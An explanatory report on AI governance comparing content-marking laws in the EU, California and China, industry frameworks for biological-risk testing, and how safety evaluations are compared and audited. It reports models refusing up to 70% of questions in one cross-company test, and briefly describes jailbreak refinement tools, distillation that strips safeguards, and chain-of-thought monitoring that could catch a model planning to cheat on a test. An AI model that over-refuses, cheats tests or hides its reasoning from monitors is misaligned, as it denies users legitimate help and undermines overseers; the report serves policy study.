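Amazon, ElevenLabs and Nvidia are not on the list, but all three use watermarks. They may think they can prove compliance without taking on the code's extra detection duties. The list is therefore a better guide to which companies have promised to help others check content than to which companies mark it.

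Alibaba and DeepSeek raise a different problem, because they release open-weight models. If a French startup builds a chatbot on one of these models, the startup is the provider and has to mark the output. The code encourages model developers to build in a watermark that such companies can use, but doesn't require it, and developers that haven't signed the code have even less reason to add one.

### California's rules

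California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. An October 2025 amendment moved the starting date for AI providers from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, which is also the EU's starting date. The Act applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. It covers images, video and audio but not text.

California is more specific than the EU about what a hidden mark must contain. The mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website. The European code only encourages most of these details and makes the model version optional. A credential containing only a signed, time-stamped statement that AI made the picture could satisfy the code but not California's law.

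The mark must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. A Content Credential alone is unlikely to meet that test, so providers will probably need a watermark too. Providers must also give users the option of a visible label and offer a free public detector. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

The 2025 amendment also places duties on other companies. From January 2027, large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, and show users what they find. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly remove this data. Sites that host AI models must not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required marks. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders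 must give users the option of embedding provenance data.

California's platform rule addresses the main gap in Europe's approach. A European provider can spend heavily on signing its images, but the records may disappear when users upload the images to a website. California requires websites to preserve the records, which gives providers a better reason to write good ones.

### China's rules

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the other two. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The standard specifies the format, so China didn't need a voluntary code to fill in the details.

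The rules require visible labels on the kinds of AI content most likely to mislead people, including chatbot text, cloned voices and realistic faces. On an image, the height of the label's characters must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Users can ask for a copy without a visible label, but the provider must make them accept responsibility for labelling it and must keep a record for at least six months.

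Files also need hidden metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated, names the provider or gives its code, and includes a reference number. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. The metadata has its own format, so a C2PA credential wouldn't satisfy the standard by itself.

Platforms must look for this metadata. If they find it, they label the post as AI-generated. If they find none but the user declares that AI made the content, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no metadata or declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. This is better than treating every unmarked file as genuine, though the last category depends on detection software that can wrongly flag a person's own work.

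### Can one product satisfy all three?

The three sets of rules differ in what they require and whom they bind:

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Providers covered** | All sizes | More than a million monthly users | Public services of all sizes |
| **Text** | Watermark from 200 tokens, under the code | Not covered | Visible label |
| **Hidden mark on images** | Signed metadata and a watermark, under the code | Detailed, hard-to-remove disclosure | Metadata in a national format |
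| **Visible label on images** | Deployers must label deepfakes | Provider must offer the option | Required where the image could mislead |
| **Public detector** | Required | Required | Not required |
| **Platforms** | Code encourages them to keep metadata | Must read, show and keep provenance data from 2027 | Must check for metadata and label posts |

For images, one product can probably satisfy all three. An image generator could write a C2PA credential with the details that California requires, add a watermark that links to a stored copy, and include the Chinese metadata in the same file. It would also print a visible label on the picture and offer everyone a free detector. The credential has to cover the finished file, so the generator must add the label and the Chinese metadata before it signs.

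Commercially, the visible label is the most burdensome requirement. A designer in Berlin won't want Chinese characters across an advertisement that European law may not require anyone to label. It would make more sense for a company to use the same hidden marks everywhere and add the visible label only for users in China. It would also need separate procedures there, such as keeping records of people who ask for unlabelled copies.

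Companies have less reason to use one system for marking text, because California has no rule for text, the EU calls for an invisible watermark, and China calls for a visible label. Anthropic and OpenAI have already made different choices about marking text outside Europe.

Few products are subject to all three rules, since the leading American chatbots aren't officially available in mainland China. Chinese developers with customers abroad, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, are the most likely to need a combined system, and neither company has signed the European code.

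## How far have developers agreed on testing for dangerous capabilities?

Developers have agreed on much less about testing than about marking. The leading developers now write the same kind of safety document and watch for much the same first biological danger, a model that could help someone without specialist training make a known weapon. But each company still decides which test result should hold back a release. Laws in Europe and California now require companies to write and follow these documents, but don't specify what that result should be.

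### Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum

Most of the joint work on testing has gone through one industry consortium, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum concentrates on the most severe risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Members' fees fund it. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, but has a policy against lobbying.

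The Frontier Model Forum manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund financed by the forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors. The forum says one grant paid for about 1,000 prompts that test whether a model could help someone make a bacterial weapon.

For membership, the Frontier Model Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company some months behind the leaders can qualify. The Forum's *Membership* also requires members to publicly acknowledge that frontier models carry serious risks, publish guidelines for evaluating them, support outside research, help fund the Forum for at least three years, and show that their safety reviews can lead them to delay or suspend a release. That last condition is the closest the Forum comes to a rule on testing, and it doesn't specify what a review would have to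 find.

Amazon and Meta joined the founders of the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, but the Forum's home page showed only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2026. The page is probably out of date rather than a sign that the two companies left, because it also featured a report from April 2025, when all six were members. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Forum's executive director in June 2026, names all six. The Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to the end of July, records the two companies joining but no departure. The home page is the only evidence that either has left since then.

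### What the Forum has published

The Forum had published 18 issue briefs by then, and eight have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. Those words are accurate because the briefs describe what members' experts think or do, and members are not required to follow them.

The first step was a common vocabulary, a taxonomy published by the Frontier Model Forum in December 2024 that classifies biological safety evaluations by method and by domain. A developer that has "tested for virology" may have asked its model multiple-choice questions, or it may have asked two groups of novices to plan an experiment, one with the model's help and one without. Both tests cover the same domain, but the second gives much better evidence about what a malicious novice could do. If developers label their methods consistently, readers can at least recognise when two results aren't comparable.

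The Frontier Model Forum's next brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), covers what to publish about biological tests. A detailed report could teach someone how to make a weapon, and even a vague one could draw attention to a promising method. The brief divides information into three tiers: what companies can tell the public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe. For example, a developer might publish its model's overall score, show the questions to a few biosecurity researchers and keep the most dangerous answers private.

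The caution is sensible, but the developer decides which results count as hazardous. A company could call an embarrassing result hazardous, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was protecting the public or its reputation.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) describes an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold, the point at which a model's biological capabilities may require further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. This is the closest the Forum's members have come to a common limit. But two companies could agree that a model had crossed the threshold and respond differently, one by adding safeguards and the other by running more tests.

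In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on safeguards, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*. It reports that every Forum member had by then outlined its safeguards, as the Seoul commitments required.

Two briefs from early 2026 cover problems that biological tests don't address. The January brief, on chain-of-thought monitorability, is about the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If that reasoning includes a plan to cheat on a test, a person or another program can catch it. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and a developer can accidentally make it less reliable, for instance by training a model to produce reasoning that looks harmless. A shared practice would be valuable because customers wouldn't notice that the reasoning had become less reliable.

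The February brief is about adversarial distillation, the large-scale copying of a rival's model through its outputs, against the rival's terms of service. Meserole told Congress that the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the model openly, anyone can use those abilities without restriction, so the original developer's tests and filters protect the public less than its own results suggest. Developers also have a commercial reason to stop this copying, which makes it easier for them to agree on this subject than on most.

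### Sharing warnings

The information-sharing agreement of March 2025 is different from the briefs, because the members signed it. It is still voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as a group trying to steal or manipulate a model
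- worrying capabilities, such as skill at developing weapons or carrying out cyberattacks

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a vaccine researcher or a would-be attacker. It planned a trial with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

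The update doesn't say how many exchanges took place or describe a case in which one company's warning led another to change its model. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Just Security's later complaint about a lack of cooperation is consistent with this report if the companies exchange warnings but don't act jointly. Meserole's testimony makes that plausible, since he asked for clearer antitrust guidance and said it would help most with distillation.

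The agreement also doesn't replace reports to the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* treats incident reporting as a separate process, in which a company normally informs a regulator within a set time after something goes wrong. Under the Forum's agreement, a member that discovers a new jailbreak can warn its rivals before anyone has used it, but it doesn't have to.

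### Four companies' rules on biological weapons

All the Forum's members have a frontier safety framework, the kind of published policy that the Seoul commitments called for. The table compares four of these frameworks on biological weapons and shows how much the "emerging consensus" leaves open. It gives the date of each version because companies revise their frameworks often.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Amazon |
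|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Document** | Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 |
| **First threshold** | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon | The model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | The model enables a non-expert to make and use a weapon reliably, with more help than public research or tools offer |
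| **Tests** | Knowledge tests, expert red-teaming, trials with and without the model | Automated tests, then deeper expert studies | "Early warning" tests, with an alert level below the threshold | Benchmarks, expert red-teaming, trials with and without the model |
| **Safeguards** | Filters for dangerous exchanges; protection against theft of the model | Safeguards against misuse and theft before release | A written safety case before general release; a recommended level of security | No public release without suitable safeguards |
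| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body | Senior executives |

The documents have the same form. Each describes a person with limited skills or resources and requires safeguards if the model would help that person too much. Insiders at each company make the final decision.

The biggest substantive difference is what companies compare their models with. Suppose a company is about to release a model that can guide novices through half the steps of making a virus, and an existing open-weight model already gives exactly the same help. The new model gives novices a lot of help compared with the tools of 2021, which is the comparison OpenAI's framework requires, but it adds nothing compared with what is publicly available now, which is the baseline in Amazon's framework. The same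 test result could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's, and the gap between the two baselines will grow as public tools improve.

Google DeepMind's threshold is based on expected harm, which depends on how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt, as well as on the model's abilities. Two analysts with the same test results could therefore disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold because they had different estimates of how many people would try to build a weapon.

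None of the four frameworks defines "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe" as a test score. No score on the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, triggers safeguards at all four companies. A fixed score could become outdated, because models improve quickly and a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be too easy next year. But without one, a company under pressure to launch a product has to decide for itself what these words mean.

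The companies' early decisions were more alike than their wording. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the alert level for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three companies acted on a warning without waiting for proof, which is better evidence of a shared norm than any of the Forum's briefs. But there were only three decisions, all made within a few months, when safeguards were ready and were little burden to the companies. They don't show what the companies would do if safeguards meant a long delay.

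The frameworks diverge more at higher levels of danger. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make one from start to finish without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Amazon's framework has only one biological threshold, so it makes no such distinction.

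### Laws that hold companies to their frameworks

The EU and California have both made these voluntary documents mandatory. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) compares how they decide which models to cover. Both count the calculations used in training, but the EU's cut-off is 10²⁵ and California's is 10²⁶, which New York has also adopted. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations would therefore fall under the EU's rules on severe risks but not California's. The number of calculations is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model, but it is a rough guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number.

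The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet the rules in Europe's AI Act. Like the separate code on marking, it is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models.

A developer that signs this chapter has to write a framework and give it to the AI Office. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines levels of risk in advance and states which it considers acceptable. It then tests the model, applies safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer may not go ahead. If the developer releases the model, it must explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office.

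Monitoring continues after a model's release. Uuk reports that the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that developers can analyse how people use a model as part of this monitoring. This can reveal behaviour that laboratory tests missed. For instance, a model that refused every dangerous question in testing might answer one of them when users split it into ten innocent-looking parts.

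Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers, with the same maximum fine that large companies face under the marking rule. The Code still lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, but a regulator can now ask the company to explain its decision and demand more evidence. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have no such power over each other.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and relies more on public disclosure. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must publish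 a summary of their assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The Act doesn't set a threshold or name a test, so a developer can comply by publishing a very high biological threshold and keeping to it. It risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it promises strict safeguards and then skips them, or if it makes a materially false statement about its risks. The risk of penalties gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks vague. But a company can't quietly drop a promise, because it must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

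The penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so it would rarely outweigh the profit from releasing a model early. The Act's protections for employees who report dangers may deter companies more, since employees are often the only people who know that their company skipped a test.

SB 53 also gives industry agreements a legal role by requiring covered developers to describe how they have incorporated national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The Forum's briefs are obvious candidates for such best practices. A developer could explain why it rejected them, but it would have to address the subject.

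### What happens when a rival releases an unsafe model

Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. These are called marginal-risk clauses because they depend on how much risk the developer would add to what already exists.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has the most detailed clause on relaxing safeguards in response to a rival. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy contained a similar clause, which required the company to acknowledge the overall danger and press the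 US government to regulate. Google DeepMind says more loosely that its adoption of its own measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Amazon doesn't need a separate clause, because its threshold already compares a model with other public tools.

The argument for these clauses is that safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher whose questions a filter keeps blocking. If an attacker can get the same help from a less careful rival's model, a company that keeps its filter would lose customers to that rival without making the public safer.

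This reasoning causes problems when several companies follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack is 1% while every developer has safeguards. One company releases an unsafe model, and the chance rises to 3%. A second company then removes its safeguards, which raises the chance only to 3.1%, because attackers already had the first model. A third does the same, and the chance rises to 3.2%. The second and third companies can each truthfully claim to have added very little risk. But if the first company now fixes its model, the chance hardly falls, because attackers can switch to one of the others.

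OpenAI's last condition only partly prevents this. A company that stays slightly safer than the least careful developer can still weaken its own safeguards a lot if that developer has almost none. The requirement to confirm the facts may be a bigger obstacle, because companies don't publish the details of their filters and a rival's test results may not be comparable with OpenAI's own.

A marginal-risk clause might also deter rivals from lowering their safeguards, much as the threat to stop cooperating does in the repeated testing game. A developer that knows others will match its lower safeguards can't expect to keep its advantage for long. This could influence the Forum's members, who watch one another closely. But it would do little to restrain a small company that releases an open-weight model and has no safeguards to bargain with, and such a release is the most likely trigger for a clause.

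Uuk reports that the AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories at the July 2026 meeting. The Office held that a developer could invoke one only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards. It chose to accept the clauses in principle and make them harder to use, rather than take the stricter position that a model's risk is unacceptable whatever competitors do. The compromise is workable if the Office demands the evidence before a company relaxes its safeguards, since a later investigation couldn't undo an open-weight release.

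In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought all developers should do together. It also dropped an earlier promise to stop training a model if adequate safeguards weren't ready. This was more candid than keeping a strict promise with an exception in a footnote, but it removed the firmest commitment any leading developer had made.

### Plans for a common authority

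*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan that went beyond separate frameworks. All three supported independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the government's role in it.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. If it works as planned, it would fill the gap the Forum's briefs leave, because a common standard for pre-release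 testing could specify which tests developers have to run and how.

The AI companies' plan is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA has real power because most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI companies' plan so far includes neither that kind of power nor government oversight. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has said what the new body could do to a company that fails a test or refuses to take one.

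The authority's scope is also uncertain. Li Jia's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn says the working group hadn't decided whether the authority would run its own tests, which could duplicate the work of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to be assessed in the first round, though the standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough. Leaving these developers out would exclude the models that are hardest to recall after a mistake.

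Meta's absence is deliberate. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea of an industry standards body, according to Hadas Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Zuckerberg then drafted an alternative, which Trump and several companies signed at the White House on 29 September. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes a single page that asks developers for four layers of safety controls but sets no penalties or timetable.

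Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised independent audits and strong internal controls. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although both were at the lunch where the others agreed on the text. The accord includes Meta, which the planned authority does not, but its members commit to less. It is closer to the White House pledge of 2023 than to a standard, and it is little more precise than that pledge despite three years of work on testing.

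*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent public statements from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in November and found a variety of proposals without clear rules.

A slower and less publicised effort may produce something more exact. Meserole's testimony cites a project at INCITS, an American committee that develops formal standards for information technology, to write a standard called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". It was still a draft in May 2026. A finished version could give auditors a common list of what a framework must contain, and California's developers would have to explain how they had used it. It might not set a common threshold, because a standard can require each company to set a limit without specifying what the limit should be.

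## Can safety test results be compared and checked?

A common threshold for dangerous capabilities would be of little use if companies measured their models in different ways. A score depends on both the model and how the developer ran the test, and outsiders rarely have enough information or access to tell how much each contributed.

### Why results on the same risk can differ

Suppose two developers each test a model on the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, and one model scores 40% and the other 50%. The second model may know more about viruses. But its developer may also have let it search the internet, written clearer instructions, or given it several attempts at each question and kept the best answer. If the models wrote out their answers, one grader may have been more lenient than the other.

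Chance also affects test results. A model that scores 40% on 322 questions might score between about 35% and 45% on another, equally hard set. It may also answer the same question differently next time. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* therefore argues that evaluators must repeat their tests and keep up with model updates.

The biggest differences between test results may come from elicitation, which is evaluators' efforts to draw out a model's abilities. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment by the testing company PRISM Eval, which built a tool that repeatedly improves jailbreaks. The jailbreaks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A developer who tested only the initial jailbreaks could therefore report that the safeguards nearly always held, even though they usually failed against the improved ones.

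Giving every model the same prompts wouldn't fully solve this problem. PRISM Eval found that techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others, so a model could look safe only because a fixed set of attacks suited a different one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the government network NAAIMES, recommends always using the same scoring rules and graders, but lets evaluators adapt the prompts to each model when testing what it can do at its best.

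Tests for dangerous capabilities normally aim to find the most a model can do. A standard for them could therefore specify how hard evaluators must try, such as how many attempts and which tools each model gets, and leave the wording of the prompts open. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record every change they make to a test and how it affected the results, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. Its guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of capabilities, and leaves out red-teaming and trials that compare people with and without a model's help.

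Two results may also describe different products. A chatbot usually consists of a model and filters that block some of its answers, and a developer can change either after the test. MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, listed Mistral Large with and without a filter as separate systems in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. If a company reports only the model's name, readers can't tell whether it was tested with a filter.

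Publishing the test conditions is easier than making everyone use the same ones. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contributed to a reporting standard called STREAM. It sets out what companies should disclose to show that their tests for chemical and biological weapons risks are rigorous. Readers still couldn't compare a 40% score with a 50% score from a test run under different conditions, but they might be able to see how the conditions differed.

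### AILuminate, a common benchmark for chatbots

MLCommons' AILuminate is the fullest attempt at a shared safety test. It measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, privacy, hate and unqualified medical or legal advice. For example, an answer fails if it enables, encourages or endorses a violent crime, and it can fail if it gives medical advice without a disclaimer.

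MLCommons has 24,000 prompts for each language. It publishes half of them for practice and keeps the other half secret for the official test, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to refuse those and little else. A group of AI models judges each answer, and people check a sample of the judgements. MLCommons also keeps the details of these graders secret, because a company could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score without having a safe product. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from examining the graders.

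The grade depends mainly on how a system compares with a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are small enough for many people to run, and uses the higher of their two failure rates. Suppose that rate is 2%, or 240 unacceptable answers to 12,000 prompts. The thresholds that Ghosh and colleagues published would then work like this:

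| Grade | Threshold | Unacceptable answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers | 0–12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate | 13–120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121–359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate | 360–719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

A chatbot with 300 unacceptable answers has a failure rate of 2.5%. That is 1.25 times the reference rate of 2%, so the chatbot is rated Good.

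The reference system is meant to improve over time, which raises the standard for every chatbot graded against it. If its failure rate fell to 1%, a chatbot with 120 unacceptable answers would drop from Very Good to Good without having changed. Grading against a rising standard is useful for a buyer choosing among current products. But a regulator who wants to know whether chatbots are becoming safer needs the failure rates, because the share of systems graded Good could stay the same while all of them improve.

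Grading errors are the largest known source of uncertainty. MLCommons designed the graders to miss as few unacceptable answers as possible, so they often flag acceptable ones. If the graders caught every unacceptable answer but also flagged 1% of the acceptable ones, a chatbot with 120 unacceptable answers would appear to have about 239, and the reference system, with 240, would appear to have about 358. The ratio between them would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, and the chatbot's grade would fall from Very Good to Good.

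Ghosh and colleagues point out that the comparison greatly reduces the effect of these errors, because the graders make similar mistakes with both systems. This is true of the middle grades, but Excellent depends on a fixed limit rather than a comparison. If the graders flag 1% of acceptable answers, a chatbot that never gave an unacceptable answer would still appear to have given 120, ten times the limit.

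### Who uses AILuminate, and what it leaves out

MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 models tested across the AILuminate benchmarks. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have had staff in the working group behind the benchmarks. This is wide participation by the standards of AI safety testing. But MLCommons tested publicly available systems, so the count doesn't show whether any company uses the grades in its release decisions.

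The AILuminate safety benchmark has changed little since its launch. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes version 1.1, but the organisation's overview page still listed version 1.0 in June 2026. That page offered public results in English and French.

AILuminate tests models on single questions, each written as if by a user with limited knowledge. An expert attacker who adapted each attempt to the model would get many more unacceptable answers. To measure part of this gap, MLCommons built a second benchmark that adds jailbreaks to the prompts, and tested 39 systems on a draft version. Three were rated Very Good on ordinary prompts, but none was rated above Good under attack, and no system did better with jailbreaks than without them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites AILuminate as evidence that models' defences weaken under deliberate attack.

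Buyers can't use those results to choose a product, because MLCommons withheld the systems' names. MLCommons also warned that the draft made grading errors too often to be relied on for high-stakes decisions. It planned to release a full version in early 2026, but in June its overview page still listed only the draft.

Even a finished version of AILuminate wouldn't show whether a model had crossed a developer's threshold for biological weapons. AILuminate measures whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, while the thresholds concern how much a model could help someone who got past its safeguards. A model that could explain how to make a virus but always refused to do so would score well on AILuminate and could still require strict protection against theft.

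### The tests that companies keep to themselves

Developers may not rely much on public benchmarks. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. They held the interviews between November 2025 and January 2026 and coded the transcripts for common themes.

Industry participants said that red-teaming, records of how people used the product, and user feedback informed real decisions. The safety tests they described didn't include published benchmarks. One participant called this an ecosystem that "constantly adapts", in contrast to the fixed tests that researchers publish. Companies rarely share these internal tests or let outsiders examine them.

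A good reason to keep tests private is that public benchmark questions can end up in the data used to train new models. One of the five participants gave each dataset an expiry date for this reason, and he was the only one who regularly updated his benchmark. Another had planned to update his but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it.

Safety benchmarks also depend on agreement about what counts as harm. One participant who worked on mental health needed repeated discussions and several rounds of labelling because clinical psychiatrists disagreed. Some other participants thought a benchmark should preserve such disagreements, since a stereotype that offends people in one country may mean little in another. Preserving disagreement may suit tests for hate speech or bias, but it would make a single pass mark hard to justify.

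Five people recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media can't represent the industry. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so the interviews are weak evidence about weapons-related tests. But the main finding agrees with earlier research, in which many benchmark users considered public benchmarks insufficient for making decisions. If so, people outside the company often can't compare the most important evidence about a product's safety.

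### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Developers can get around some of this secrecy by running their private tests on each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in a pilot exercise in the summer of 2025. Each tested models the other had already released, with some of the external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Felstead argues that such testing can reveal a company's blind spots about its own models.

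OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. The Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with harmful requests. So each company published at least one unflattering result about its own products, which makes the findings more credible.

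The results still don't produce a ranking, because a test that penalised only false statements would favour the Claude models, while one that penalised refusals would favour OpenAI's. Each company also knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working on them. The models were already on the market, so the results came too late to affect their release. Both companies took part voluntarily, and neither committed to repeating the exercise with later models.

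### What independent evaluators need

An outside organisation can test several developers' models with the same methods, but only if the developers give it enough access. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders can confirm a company's results and add expertise, and its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how members use them "where appropriate". The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, has tried to define the minimum conditions for outside testing.

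The Forum's standard, AEF-1, dates from 4 December 2025. As Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, explain, it calls for:

- access to the model, at least through open-ended questions and ideally to its internal workings
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over what to test, which methods to use and how to present the results

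AEF-1 sets terms for the relationship between evaluators and developers but doesn't prescribe a test, so two evaluators could both meet it and get different results for the same model. It would still make some weak assessments easier to recognise, such as those in which the developer chose the questions or allowed only two days for testing.

SecureBio follows AEF-1 and adds its own rules. It doesn't let developers remove findings because they are unfavourable. It withholds dangerous information and protected intellectual property, and states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. Because SecureBio decides what to withhold, this partly addresses the worry that a company could hide an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous.

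An assessor who spends months inside a company may become less independent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating assessors so they don't become too familiar with the developer. It also warns that an assessment loses credibility if the developer has too much control over the assessors' notes. But the developer has a legitimate interest in preventing leaks, so the paper suggests measures such as company-managed computers and logs of what the assessors do.

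Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a company can normally read the private questions they send to a model on its servers and could use them to prepare its next model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. In a post about the work, three Google DeepMind employees wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expected this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. If the method works at a larger scale, evaluators could reuse a hidden test for longer and compare more models with it.

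### Government testers

The international network of government institutes has run three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. Joint tests can, in principle, show whether different evaluators get the same result, but Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the language tests, Singapore ran the models in ten languages on its own platform. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran at least some tests in the agent exercise, but the reports don't record Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three.

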